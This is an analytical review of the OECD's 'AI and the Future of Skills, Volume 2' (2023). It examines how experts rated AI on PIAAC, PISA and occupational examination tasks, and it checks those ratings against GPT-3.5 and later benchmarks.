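# The OECD's "AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2" (2023): methods for evaluating AI capabilities

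## What the report set out to measure and how it consulted experts

The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* is a 180-page study of how to measure what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and compare it with human skills. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on economic and social policy and runs large international tests of skills. Its Centre for Educational Research and Innovation (CERI) published the volume in November 2023. A small CERI team led by Stuart Elliott planned the work and wrote or co-wrote six of the nine chapters, and outside computer scientists and evaluation specialists wrote the other three. The OECD credits the German labour ministry with supporting the wider programme that includes the study.

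The volume is mainly about method. The team tried out three sources of evidence: experts' judgements of AI on education tests, experts' judgements of AI on tasks from occupational examinations, and results from direct tests of AI systems. These trials produced figures for AI performance, and the team wanted to know how far it could trust them.

### The project and its stages

The work began with a 2016 pilot in which Elliott asked 11 computer scientists whether current technology could answer the questions in the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills. In 2019 CERI built a larger project on the pilot, AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS), with a six-year plan to develop a way of assessing AI at regular intervals. In his foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* (2021), Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, wrote of first steps towards a "PISA for AI", a reference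 to the OECD's test of school students.

Volume 1 grew out of a workshop in October 2020, where psychologists presented the skill lists and tests of their fields and computer scientists described how they evaluate their own systems. In the closing chapter, *Building an assessment of artificial intelligence capabilities*, Elliott recalls that the team had hoped to settle on one comprehensive list of skills with matching tests, but the experts persuaded it to combine several approaches. Volume 2 covers the second stage, in 2021 and 2022, when the team tried those approaches. A third stage, building indicators, led to the nine five-level scales that the OECD released in beta in 2025.

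### What a useful measure of AI would look like

In *Overview*, the first chapter of Volume 2, Staneva compares the measures the team wanted to GDP growth, inflation and the unemployment rate. A minister can act on the unemployment rate without knowing how statisticians sample households. Measures of AI should likewise give people outside the field a broad view of complicated developments in AI and help them decide whether those developments call for a change in policy.

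Any such measure has to be valid (reflecting the capability it is supposed to reflect), reliable (giving consistent information) and fair (treating different AI systems equally). Staneva adds four requirements that follow from the intended audience. The measures should be understandable, which the team took to mean a set of 5 to 10, each with a few levels and a plain description of what AI can do at each level. They should also be comprehensive, covering every aspect of AI that matters for its large-scale effects. This is difficult with so few measures, and the team's solution was to build each one from many components, which specialists could also consult separately.

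The other two requirements are that the measures be repeatable and relevant to policy. Because AI changes fast, the measures must be repeated, which requires standardised instruments and an institution that can keep obtaining expert input. This proved demanding, because a method that gives sound results once cannot be repeated if the experts will not come back or cost too much. For the OECD, relevance to policy means comparing AI with people, because an education ministry can learn little about what schools should teach from an AI score with no human equivalent.

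### Why the team began with tests for people

Staneva divides measures of AI into direct and indirect ones. A direct measure comes from running AI systems on a standardised test, such as ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a picture. An indirect measure is a second-hand assessment, such as a survey in which experts estimate how well AI would do. Experts rely heavily on the direct results they know, so the two kinds of measure are not fully separate.

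The AIFS team started with indirect measures, for reasons that Baret, Révai and colleagues give in the second chapter, which describes the project's methods. Computer scientists had produced many direct measures, but these often covered narrow tasks, and nobody had combined them into broad abilities that a policy maker would recognise. The direct measures also left out some skills that matter in people and did not always allow a comparison with human performance. A test that thousands of people have already taken allows that comparison.

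The team was also unhappy with earlier research on automation. In a much-cited 2017 study, Frey and Osborne had AI researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not from one-line descriptions of tasks, then extended the result statistically to about 700 occupations. Révai, Staneva and Baret object in the opening chapter of Volume 1 that such descriptions barely indicate how hard a task is, so each expert must fill the gaps with assumptions. A test question shows exactly what the person answering has to work with, so two raters are at least judging the same task.

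One of the two OECD tests the team used was the Survey of Adult Skills, part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It tests people aged 16 to 65 in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. About 250,000 people in 39 countries and economies took part in its first cycle. The 57 literacy questions use texts such as job advertisements, web pages and e-mails, and the 56 numeracy questions use material such as budgets, tables and graphs. PIAAC places questions and people on the same 500-point scale, which is divided into six levels, from "below Level 1" to Level 5. Someone in the middle of a level can answer about 67% of the questions at that level. In an easy literacy question, the reader finds one piece of information in a short text. At Levels 4 and 5, the texts are long and contain competing information, and the reader has to draw inferences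 and use background knowledge.

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Its scale has a mean of 500 points and a standard deviation of 100, and its science scores are divided into six levels. Students at the lowest level recall simple facts, while those at the highest use conceptual models to explain phenomena and can follow the design of a scientific study. The AIFS team used 20 science questions that the OECD had already published. For both tests, the experts rated AI on each question, so the team could see how the ratings changed as questions became harder for people.

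Computer scientists had doubts from the start about using human tests to evaluate AI. A person who answers 20 questions about percentages correctly can almost certainly answer another, and can also do many things the test doesn't check, such as keeping a question in mind long enough to answer it. Elliott explains that a test covers some capabilities and leaves the tester to assume the rest, and that testers can't safely make the same assumptions about AI because its cognitive capacities differ from people's. One example Elliott gives is common-sense reasoning, which testers rarely examine in adults because they can take it for granted.

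In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter of Volume 1, Hernández-Orallo concludes from the example of games that human tests cannot be used directly to measure AI's abilities. Computers became better than people at chess in the late 1990s but took about another 20 years to reach human level at Go, which looks similar to a person, and the programs that did so worked in a completely different way. The example is strongest for systems built for one task. It is weaker for a language model that handles many subjects, though even then a good score doesn't show how far the ability extends.

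Révai and colleagues describe two further problems that came up in the 2016 pilot. The first is overfitting. Developers can often train a system to answer a particular set of questions, but the system may still be unable to answer similar ones. The second is that the same question may test different abilities in a person and a machine. For example, counting the objects in a picture is a simple numeracy exercise for an adult, but for a machine the hard part is identifying the objects, so a wrong answer is evidence about its vision rather than its arithmetic.

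The team kept the human tests despite the objections, which were one reason it added direct measures to the second stage.

### How the team combined expert opinions

The team needed a way to combine the opinions of several specialists into one estimate. Researchers call the structured methods for doing so expert knowledge elicitation, and use them where direct evidence is thin or scattered. The experts were to judge what existing techniques could do, and Baret and colleagues stress that, unlike many applications of these methods, this one was "not primarily a forecasting task". No single expert knows everything about these techniques, because the knowledge is technical, goes out of date quickly and is spread across many subfields. The team also asked a supplementary question about the future, with a horizon of five years, a period familiar to researchers from writing grant applications.

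When experts give opposite answers about what AI can do now, they cannot all be right, although they can reasonably differ about what it will do in the future. Baret and colleagues considered consensus highly desirable because current capabilities "should be knowable".

Methods for eliciting expert judgement range from behavioural to mathematical. In a behavioural approach, a small group discusses the question, often with a facilitator, and seeks a common judgement. This suits complex questions and mixed groups, and it lets people who know less about a point defer to those who know more. But the group may adopt an extreme or overconfident position, or follow its most forceful member. In a mathematical approach, many experts answer separately and the researchers average their answers. This prevents anyone from dominating, and random errors tend to cancel out, but a plain average gives specialists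 in the relevant subfield no more weight than anyone else. Researchers can weight experts by their performance on test questions, but valid weights are hard to obtain and the procedure may put the experts off.

The 2016 pilot took a largely behavioural approach, bringing 11 experts together for a two-day meeting. This was a good way to work out what the rating task should mean, but it was expensive, limited the number of people who could come, and left them little time to think alone. After a meeting on elicitation methods in March 2021, and with COVID-19 ruling out travel, the team adopted a modified version of the Delphi method as a compromise.

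In a classical Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and answer it again, repeating the process until they converge. Anonymity protects them from pressure to conform, and the feedback lets them learn from one another. In the AIFS version, experts first rated AI on each question individually in an online survey, and the team gave them feedback on the group's ratings. They then met online for three or four hours to discuss the results and share references to recent research. After the meeting, the team invited them to revise their ratings. The team added the meeting to the classical method because on some questions only one or two experts might know of a system that could do the task, and it wanted those experts to be able to tell the others.

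None of the experts went back to revise a rating, and the team dropped the option from later studies. Baret and colleagues explain, plausibly, that the survey was long and that the experts had often said in the meeting how they would change their answers, so it was impractical to press them to fill in the form again.

The loss of the second round is still serious, because that is when experts in a Delphi study rate again after discussion. Without it, the ratings show only what each expert thought before the meeting, and the only record of the discussion's effect is the team's account of what people said. The spread of the ratings therefore probably overstates how much the experts still disagreed at the end, though there is no way to tell by how much. The experts voiced agreement in the meetings, but they did so in front of colleagues, under the kind of social pressure that anonymous rounds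 are meant to remove.

### The recruitment experiment

The early studies relied on a core group of 10 to 15 experts who had worked with the team for some time. The team planned a larger survey in 2022 with the PISA science questions to find out whether many more experts would give different or more robust results. It also used the recruitment as an experiment.

The team drew up a list of 170 experienced computer scientists in 19 countries. The core experts had recommended 119 of them, and the team found the other 51 through sources such as laboratory web pages and conference lists. Adding 19 graduate students brought the total to 189 people. In its first e-mail to the scientists, the team gave few details and mainly asked whether they would like to learn more, on the theory that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one.

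| | Scientists recommended by core experts | Scientists found by the team | Graduate students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 119 | 51 | 19 | 189 |
| Showed interest | 34 | 10 | 19 | 63 |
| Completed the survey | 13 | 5 | 15 | 33 |

The totals overstate the response because they count only the students who answered the team's advertisements, which went out through university forums and the core experts. Each student was to receive EUR 250, and 15 finished, compared with only 18 of the 170 experienced scientists. Scientists who had been recommended made up 77% of those who replied and 70% of the list, and the difference in response between them and the other scientists was not statistically significant. Baret and colleagues still stress the value of personal referrals, citing the 77%.

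The team randomly divided the 44 experienced scientists who had shown interest into four groups of 11. It offered the first group EUR 800, the second co-authorship of a future publication, the third both, and the fourth nothing. Offering both worked best. More than half of those offered only the fee completed the survey (at least six people), compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship (at most two). The response without any incentive was also low. The fee very likely helped, but the groups were too small to show by how much. When the survey asked people why they had taken part, interest in the assessment and its questions was the strongest motive and co-authorship the weakest.

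Most of those who withdrew cited a lack of time or interest. Scientists in industry often also worried about business secrecy, and EUR 800 may have been too little to attract them. The team considered giving each expert only part of the questions, but that design needs a larger sample than the team could get. In the volume's last chapter, *Project goals, constraints and next steps*, Elliott estimates that the project could recruit from a worldwide pool of "probably several hundred" qualified people.

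The new recruits' ratings of AI on the science questions were broadly similar to the core experts' ratings, and the team decided to keep working with small groups it already knew. That decision is hard to fault on grounds of cost. But the larger survey was not a fully independent check on the core experts' judgement, because they had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced scientists who completed it.

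## Experts' ratings of AI on reading, mathematics and science tests

In three studies, the AIFS team asked computer scientists to rate AI's ability to answer test questions. The 2016 pilot and a follow-up in 2021 and 2022 used PIAAC literacy and numeracy questions, and a separate 2022 study used PISA science questions. The literacy ratings rose between the pilot and the follow-up, as expected given the progress in language technology. The numeracy ratings fell, which the team found implausible, and it spent much of its later work on method trying to find out why.

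### What the experts had to judge

In 2016, the experts answered Yes, Maybe or No when asked whether AI could solve each test question. Some chose Maybe when they did not know, and others when they meant a hesitant Yes. In the follow-up, experts therefore answered the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" by choosing 0% (a firm No), 25%, 50% (Maybe), 75%, 100% (a firm Yes) or "Don't know". A rating of 25% means the expert thinks AI probably cannot do the task, not that AI would get a quarter of it right.

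Nobody had built a system for PIAAC or PISA, so the experts had to imagine one. In 2016 and 2021 the team told them to assume that developers had USD 1 million and one year to adapt techniques already described in the literature to the test, for example by training a system on similar questions. Several experts thought the budget unrealistically small, and in 2022 the team replaced it with the scale of a major commercial AI development project. The team also let the experts ignore trivial obstacles, such as having to click on an answer.

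For PIAAC, the team counted ratings of 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and left out undecided experts. It labelled a question solvable if more than half of the remaining experts said Yes. AI's score was the share of questions labelled solvable, excluding any on which the experts tied. For PISA, the team averaged all the ratings on each question and then averaged across questions.

The OECD considers the majority score comparable to a human test score, but not the average score, because an average shows only how confident the experts are. But the majority score isn't a predicted mark either. If six out of ten experts were sure that AI could answer every question and four were sure that it couldn't answer any, AI would score 100% by majority and 60% on average. An adult's PIAAC score, by contrast, reflects answers that people gave to the test questions.

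### Literacy: a plausible rise

The detailed PIAAC results are in a companion report, the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). Experts judged by majority vote that AI could answer 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. Almost all the improvement was on questions above the easiest level.

| Difficulty of literacy questions | Number of questions | AI, 2016 | AI, 2021 | Average adult |
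|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 20% |

The experts' ratings also varied with the kind of reading. In 2021 they expected AI to answer 94% of the questions that require finding information, 71% of those about how parts of a text relate to one another, and 44% of those that require evaluating a text. The average adult's figures were 57%, 43% and 37%, so AI's expected lead was smallest on the evaluation questions, where readers have to use their own knowledge.

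In Volume 2 the OECD says that AI performs as well as or better than 90% of adults in literacy. The figure comes from adding the 54% of adults who score below Level 3 to the 35% who are at Level 3, so it holds only if AI matches or beats everyone in the Level 3 band. AI probably doesn't do that on Level 3 questions, because its 68% is almost the same as the 67% expected of an adult in the middle of the band, and adults nearer the top would do better.

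On the whole test, AI looks stronger than the mid-Level 3 adult, with 80% against 67%, though the mid-Level 4 adult scores 86%. But much of AI's lead over the mid-Level 3 adult comes from the hardest questions, and the experts reached a majority on only ten of those. It is safer to conclude that the experts expected AI to outperform 54% of adults and to perform about as well as another 35%.

Only six of the 11 experts took part both times, so the rise since 2016 could also have come from the change of experts. However, the ratings of those six rose even more, from 48% to 85% by majority. The OECD describes the increases in individual experts' average ratings as statistically significant, with p-values of 0.08 for the full groups and 0.05 for the six. Those values fit one-sided tests, which can detect only a rise. Two-sided tests would give about 0.15 and 0.10, so the statistical evidence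 is weaker than "statistically significant" suggests.

Progress in the field supports the ratings better. From 2018, developers produced large pre-trained language models such as GPT and BERT, which greatly improved results on language benchmarks. The experts knew those results, so the results do not independently confirm their ratings, but they do suggest that the experts applied their knowledge sensibly. The experts also largely agreed with one another. On an average literacy question, 78% of those who gave a definite answer were on the majority side, although one rating in five was "Maybe" or "Don't know".

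### Numeracy: one system or many

In the follow-up, AI's numeracy score was 66%, about 14 percentage points lower than in 2016. Its score on the hardest questions fell by 35 points. The 66% figure combines the ratings of the 11 experts who took part in 2021 and four specialists who joined in 2022.

The original 11 experts had split into two groups of similar size, one rating AI low on almost every question and the other rating it high. They differed mainly in the kind of system they had in mind. PIAAC's numeracy questions include graphs, tables, maps and photographs, and the team had asked the experts to rate a single system that could handle them all. Some experts nevertheless treated each type of question as a separate problem. Others imagined a system with general mathematical ability, which could also answer similar questions that were not on the test.

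The experts disagreed, for example, on a question that shows a salesperson's logbook and asks for the travel expenses for the last trip. The answer requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. The optimists argued that developers could train an existing question-answering system on enough similar tables. The pessimists accepted that this might work for the logbook, but thought that a single system for the whole test would take far more effort. Both groups seemed to agree that a collection of narrow systems could solve the test and that developers could not yet build a system with general mathematical ability.

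The same dispute arose over literacy. Some experts thought a system could find many answers by matching the wording of a question to the text, while others required it to interpret the meaning. But the experts agreed more on literacy, because the questions are mostly text and researchers already had benchmarks that resembled them.

When experts are this evenly divided, one vote can decide the result. Suppose, in an invented example, that five of 11 experts vote No on a question, four vote Yes and two vote Maybe. The Maybes are left out, so No wins five to four and the question counts as unsolvable. If one expert switches from No to Yes, it counts as solvable. The average rating, with No as 0%, Maybe as 50% and Yes as 100%, rises only from 45% to 55%. The average is steadier, but it suggests middling ability when most of the experts hold firm and opposite views.

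The experts' votes on the numeracy questions were often close. In 2021, the majority held 62% of the definite votes on an average question, compared with 74% in 2016, and the experts reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions. The standard deviation of their individual averages, which measures how far the experts typically were from the group's mean, rose from 22.3 percentage points in 2016 to 35.1 in 2021. For literacy and science, it was between 14.5 and 17.3 percentage points.

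The experts gave firmer answers about numeracy than about literacy. Only 12% of their numeracy ratings in the follow-up were "Maybe" or "Don't know". Firm answers did not necessarily mean that the experts agreed, because they could be quite certain while thinking of different AI systems.

The fall in numeracy ratings between 2016 and 2021 is weak evidence of a change in AI. Of the six experts who took part both times, four gave higher ratings in 2021, one hardly changed, and Vasile Rus went from an average of 70% to 2%. Rus explained that he had assumed a much more general system the second time. By majority vote among these six, AI improved at every level of difficulty, for example from 54% to 93% on Level 3 questions. The OECD concludes that AI's numeracy capabilities probably changed little over the period. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on the experts' discussion and the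 limited research on such problems at the time, because the ratings can support either a rise or a fall.

### The second round with four specialists

In September 2022 the team asked four specialists in AI for mathematical reasoning to rate the numeracy questions under new instructions. The specialists received a description of the skills the test covers, with nine example questions. Each had to sketch a single system for the whole test before rating how it would do on each question. Requiring a single design was a sensible response to the dispute over general and narrow systems.

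The four specialists found the task clear, but their ratings still had a standard deviation of 24.0. One rated AI very low, one mostly high, and two in between. Their combined scores were close to those of the original 11 experts, so the new instructions made the task clearer without changing the overall result much.

The specialists had nearly the same view of the technology but still gave very different ratings, because they disagreed about whether to count progress expected within the next year. Language models trained for mathematics, such as Google's Minerva, had appeared since the first round. The three specialists with middling to high ratings reasoned that, at this pace, a development project would succeed in less than a year. The fourth agreed that AI would probably solve the test within a year, but he rated it as it stood, when it could not yet do so.

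The question was about present AI capabilities, but it asked experts to imagine a development project, so they also had to forecast the project's results. The OECD proposes shorter time frames in future instructions, which should help. Removing the project altogether would change the question, because the experts would then be rating only finished products, and no developer had made one for these tests.

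### Science ratings from a larger group

The team also used the new instructions for the 20 PISA science questions. It collected ratings first from 12 core experts and then from the 33 respondents in the recruitment experiment, who answered online without contact with one another. The table shows each group's average confidence that AI could solve the questions.

| Difficulty of science questions | Core experts | Larger group |
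|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 78% | 73% |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 62% | 53% |
| Levels 5 and 6 | 56% | 45% |

Both groups were less confident about harder questions, and their ratings varied to a similar degree. The OECD concluded that more experts "do not add value to the results", at least not enough to justify the cost of recruiting them.

The gap between the groups grows from 5 points on the easiest questions to 11 on the hardest, where the core experts lean slightly towards Yes and the larger group slightly towards No. The groups also differed in more than size. The core experts had already worked on PIAAC and saw the science questions in advance, while almost half of the recruits were graduate students. A difference of this size may not matter much for a broad picture of AI, but it would matter if the team wanted to know which of the hardest questions AI could solve.

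### A check against GPT-3.5

Because two groups of experts can agree and both be wrong, the team compared the ratings with GPT-3.5's answers to 16 of the 20 science questions. GPT-3.5 is the OpenAI language model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

GPT-3.5 answered 12 of the 16 questions correctly, including all those at Levels 1 and 2. With an average confidence of 50% as the cut-off, the experts had correctly predicted 13 of the 16 results (11 of the 12 successes and two of the four failures). On the three they got wrong, their average confidence was not far from the cut-off, at 47% for a question that GPT-3.5 solved and 55% and 62% for two that it did not.

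Elliott describes this as a close match and concludes that the combined ratings are valid, but sixteen questions are too few to support that conclusion. Someone who knew nothing about AI and called every question solvable would have been right on 12, only one fewer than the experts. The check would probably have exposed experts who thought most of these questions were beyond AI, so a gross error is unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that the experts can identify the questions AI will fail.

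GPT-3.5's answers are also an imperfect standard for judging the experts' ratings, because the experts were rating what developers could achieve by adapting existing techniques, not what one finished model could do. If GPT-3.5 solved a question, AI could solve it, so the 47% rating was too low. But a system adapted to the test might have solved the questions that GPT-3.5 failed, so the ratings of 55% and 62% were not necessarily wrong. Strictly, then, the comparison tests the experts only on the 12 questions that GPT-3.5 solved. Since the questions were already public, some may also have been in its training data.

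### What the experts expected by 2026

The team also asked for forecasts. Volume 2 does not report them and is inconsistent about how far ahead the pilot looked. Baret and colleagues mention five years in one passage, and both five years and 10 to 20 years in another. The published forecasts were for ten years ahead. The summary of the pilot's results in the OECD's *Assessment of computer capabilities to answer questions* refers to three computer scientists' projections for 2026.

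According to the OECD companion report, the three experts in 2016 expected, by majority vote, that AI would solve 91% of Level 3 literacy questions in 2026 and 80% of those at Level 4 and above. For numeracy, they expected 86% and 40% respectively. These three had been the most sceptical of the pilot group about numeracy, and their 40% for 2026 was lower than the score the full group gave to 2016 AI.

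A professor's response to Elliott's work, in *Skills for Future Workers* in Issues in Science and Technology, summarised the expert view more cautiously. According to the response, computers would be able to do Level 2 literacy tasks within roughly ten years, and perhaps Level 3 tasks, but few harder ones.

By 2021 the experts were far more optimistic. Most of the 11 expected AI to solve every literacy and numeracy question by 2026, and the four specialists, who each gave the numeracy test a single overall rating, agreed. The 100% in the companion report means that most experts with a definite opinion said Yes to each question, not that they were certain of a perfect score.

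Tests of language models soon made the literacy forecast look reasonable, but the models were weaker in mathematics. The OECD cites a 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues in which the largest version of GPT-3 averaged 44% across tests in 57 subjects and did especially badly in those that required calculation. In 2023 the AIFS project commissioned tests of GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 on PISA reading, mathematics and science. That year Frieder and colleagues found that GPT-4 did well in undergraduate mathematics but often failed at graduate level. PIAAC tests percentages, simple formulas and basic statistics, so by then the main obstacle was probably the format of the questions, not the mathematics.

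Leading models now solve mathematical problems well beyond graduate level, and a single general model can work with text, tables and images. These are largely the abilities that the pessimistic experts said AI lacked in 2021. The 2021 forecast therefore looks broadly right, and the 2016 forecast for the hardest numeracy questions looks much too low. But this evidence is indirect, and a forecast of 100% allows for no mistakes. A model that is good at advanced mathematics may still fail to count bottles partly hidden by their packaging, the PIAAC question on which experts had given AI their lowest rating.

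In the 2021 discussion of numeracy, some of the experts with lower ratings described a single model trained on many tasks and many kinds of data at once. Developers went on to build something much closer to this than to one optimist's proposal, a program that would sort the questions by type and pass each to a specialised system. The low ratings therefore did not come from a poor sense of where the technology was going.

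## Experts' ratings of AI on occupational tasks

School and adult skills tests cover reading, calculation and scientific reasoning, but most jobs also need specialised knowledge, and many need physical skill. In 2022 the AIFS team therefore asked experts to rate AI on 13 tasks from examinations used to certify or license workers in six occupations. The experts could often name the step at which a machine would fail, but the team did not find a dependable way to turn such judgements into a rating of the whole task.

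### Why the team turned to occupational examinations

Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, who describe the choice of tasks in Volume 2, argue that occupational examinations suit machines better than tests of general ability, because nobody can safely infer from a general test what else a machine can do. A machine that makes a joint to specification in a welding examination has done part of a welder's work. The team hoped that such concrete tasks would also avoid the dispute over general and narrow systems that had divided the experts who rated AI on numeracy.

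The pass mark can be used to compare AI with people even where no data on human candidates exist, because it is the minimum score a worker needs to enter the occupation. The team used examinations from two countries to account for differences in practice. German apprentices take final examinations under national rules. In the United States, states set their own rules, and more than 1,000 occupations are regulated in at least one state but fewer than 60 in all 50.

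In one task, a nurse moves a stroke patient who is paralysed on the right side from bed to wheelchair and back. The nurse must identify the patient, explain the procedure and position the patient's body safely. In another, a technical product designer proposes changes to a kitchen tool, apparently the lid of a container. The designer works from drawings and a description of what the tool should do, calculates the missing dimensions and draws the result with computer-aided design (CAD) software. A third task is chemical waving, in which a cosmetologist wraps a client's hair around rods to give it a lasting wave. The other tasks range from filling in the Latin names of teeth to welding two pieces of aluminium.

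Examinations like these leave out much of working life, so an AI system that passed the nursing task might still do a nurse's job poorly. They are uncommon in management, sales and agriculture, and they mostly test occupational skills. Staneva and colleagues cite a review of German vocational assessment in which 60% of the instruments tested occupation-specific competence and only 9% tested social competence.

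### The first study

Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports both of the team's studies. In July 2022, twelve computer scientists, four of them robotics specialists, spent a week on an online survey and later met for three hours to discuss the results. They used the same 0% to 100% scale as in the education studies to rate their confidence that AI could carry out each task. The team again asked about existing techniques, adapted to the task, and told the experts to judge the final product regardless of how a machine produced it.

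Average confidence ranged from 10% to 92%. When the team grouped the ratings into Yes and No, as it had for PIAAC, at least seven of the 12 experts gave the same answer on nine of the 13 tasks. The majority considered four of these tasks feasible for AI and five not. Kalamova calls this level of agreement "full consensus", although as many as five experts could have held the opposite view. The experts reached no majority on the manicure, the weld, a 3D model in CAD and an office task, apparently the analysis of complaints in spreadsheets.

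Individual experts' averages over all the tasks ranged from 30% for José Hernández-Orallo to 73% for Guillaume Avrin, with the other ten between 40% and 60%. The four roboticists gave higher ratings on average than the other eight experts, but Kalamova warns against reading much into a comparison of such small groups. Avrin is a roboticist and Hernández-Orallo is not, so even if each of the other ten had averaged exactly 50%, the roboticists would have been about eight points ahead.

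The length of the task descriptions may also have affected the ratings. Most tasks with short descriptions scored higher than those with long ones. For example, giving a manicure, which was described briefly, received 35%, while chemical waving, which was described in detail, received 19%. A short description may hide difficulties, but a manicure may also be easier and safer than applying chemicals to someone's head. The study cannot separate these explanations because no task had both a long and a short description.

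Missing detail in the task descriptions caused problems for the experts. The instructions for the 3D model did not specify the object, so one expert could picture a cup and another a car. The description of chemical waving did not mention hair type, which affects how long the product must stay on. Some experts searched the internet to find out what the work involved. The team had also given no guidance on what robot hardware to assume, so the experts relied on what they knew about current robots.

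### Easy and hard parts of a task

The experts also marked which steps of each task AI could carry out independently. They found this breakdown helpful, and it is more informative than the ratings of whole tasks. In the table, most of the 12 experts considered the easy steps feasible, while fewer than five said the same of the hard ones.

| | Language and reasoning | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
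| Easy | Retrieving technical terms; using correct grammar and spelling | Selecting materials; keeping a cosmetology workplace clean |
| Moderate | Writing concisely and suitably for the reader; documenting work steps | Manicure techniques; assembling technical parts |
| Hard | Combining knowledge into a product design; communicating with patients; presenting new ideas | Placing rods in hair; removing rough edges from metal parts |

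The experts' ratings depended as much on the surroundings as on the action. They thought robots could do far more in a factory, where conditions are predictable, than in a home, and they still considered it hard for a robot to pick an object out of clutter. Hair is difficult to handle because it is flexible, and any work on a human body raises safety concerns. Time pressure adds to the difficulty because a robot may have to react both quickly and safely.

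A machine that can do every step may still fail at the whole task, because errors accumulate. Suppose a task has ten steps and a robot completes each with 95% reliability. If the errors are independent and the robot cannot correct them, it will complete the task only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 90% per step, the figure falls to 35%. If the robot that is 95% reliable could notice each failure and retry the step once, it would finish about 98% of the time. But a retry is only possible if the first failure did no lasting harm, which is a reasonable assumption when the task is editing a spreadsheet but not when it is helping a patient out of bed.

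### The second study and its scoring

When the experts explained their ratings, they often named a capability that AI lacked, such as dexterity, so in September 2022 the team tried asking them to rate capabilities directly. The team kept nine of the tasks, added videos and revised job analyses, and used a list of 18 capabilities from the McKinsey Global Institute's 2017 report *A Future that Works*. The list includes natural language understanding, logical reasoning, creativity, social and emotional sensing, fine motor skills and mobility. Each capability has three levels. For fine motor skills, a machine can handle large solid objects at level 1, can pick up an egg at level 2, and has high human dexterity at level 3.

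The team chose the most relevant capabilities for each task. For each capability, the experts gave the level AI had reached and the level a person would need. The invented example below shows how one expert might have rated the task of moving a patient.

| Capability | AI's level | Level a person needs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language understanding | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensory perception | 2 | 2 | 1 |
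| Mobility | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gross motor skills | 1 | 3 | 0 |

A capability scores 1 if AI meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. This expert's score for the task is three out of four, or 75%. If a second expert's score were 25%, the average would be 50%.

Kalamova's account is inconsistent about whether AI has to exceed the human requirement or only equal it. The difference is large on a three-level scale. If AI has to exceed the requirement, the expert in the example gives 25% instead of 75%, and no AI could score on a capability for which people need level 3.

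Even the more generous rule doesn't show whether AI can do the task. The robot in the example meets three of the four requirements: it understands the instructions, sees the patient and can cross the room. But it cannot support the patient's weight, so it cannot move the patient out of bed. Kalamova acknowledges that the method treats all capabilities as equally important and that meeting most of them might not be enough. A stricter rule would count a task as feasible only if AI met every requirement, but it could wrongly exclude tasks that a machine could do without one of those capabilities.

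Across the nine tasks, the experts doubted that AI met the job requirements in any broad area. Their ratings were lowest for social and emotional capabilities and highest for language understanding, recognition of known patterns, and mobility. The results for four capabilities came from only one or two tasks. The task scores did not consistently match the confidence ratings from July.

### What the experts objected to

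Most of the experts found the categories vague. The list gives the results of a web crawl as an example of language generation, although that is closer to information retrieval, which has its own category. It separates navigation from mobility but puts social and emotional sensing together. The examples for the lowest level of social and emotional sensing are object detection, light status and temperature, which have little to do with emotions and are the same examples given for the lowest level of sensory perception.

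The experts also disliked the scale. It had few concrete examples, the meaning of "human-level" was unclear, and they thought most capabilities needed at least five levels. They were unsure whether to rate AI's general ability or its ability in the particular task, and whether to imagine a humanoid robot or specialised equipment, working alone or assisting a person. They also needed to know whether being better than a human meant being faster, more accurate or something else. Some admitted that they expected more of people than of machines in social situations.

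These problems also affected the scores. Many experts answered "Don't know" when asked for AI's level, and the team excluded those answers. It also excluded "Capability not required for AI", an option that some experts wanted to replace with "capability not available in AI". If any of them chose the existing option to mean that AI lacked the capability, the calculation left out some of AI's clearest failures and the scores were too high.

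Elliott calls the exercise "only a partial success" and concludes that tasks like these are better for exploring how people might use AI at work than for measuring what AI can currently do. That is a fair reading, because a rater has to judge every capability a task needs and how they combine, while a short test question involves far fewer. The team planned to use the tasks to study how jobs might change, with AI experts, job analysts and psychologists working out which steps a machine could take over and which would remain for the worker. For its scales, the team turned to O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which uses specific tasks to illustrate different levels of a skill.

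### How the judgements on office and design work have held up

The experts rated AI a few months before ChatGPT was released. In later meetings, they said that ChatGPT had overcome some of the moderate difficulties with language, but that such models still had difficulty with complex instructions and with several kinds of input at once.

Researchers have since tested AI directly on professional work. The tests do not include the 13 examination tasks, but some of the work is similar. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested AI on tasks that experienced professionals created from their own work in 44 mostly digital occupations. Other professionals compared the results from AI models and human experts without being told which was which. On 220 of the tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time. Newer models have raised the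 best result to roughly 74%. AI could therefore probably now do the spreadsheet analysis that the experts disagreed about in 2022.

But the GDPval tasks come with full instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse and struggled particularly to work out the context. This fits Elliott's account of the 2022 discussions, in which the experts talked mostly about abilities that schools do not usually teach, such as recognising what needs doing in a workplace.

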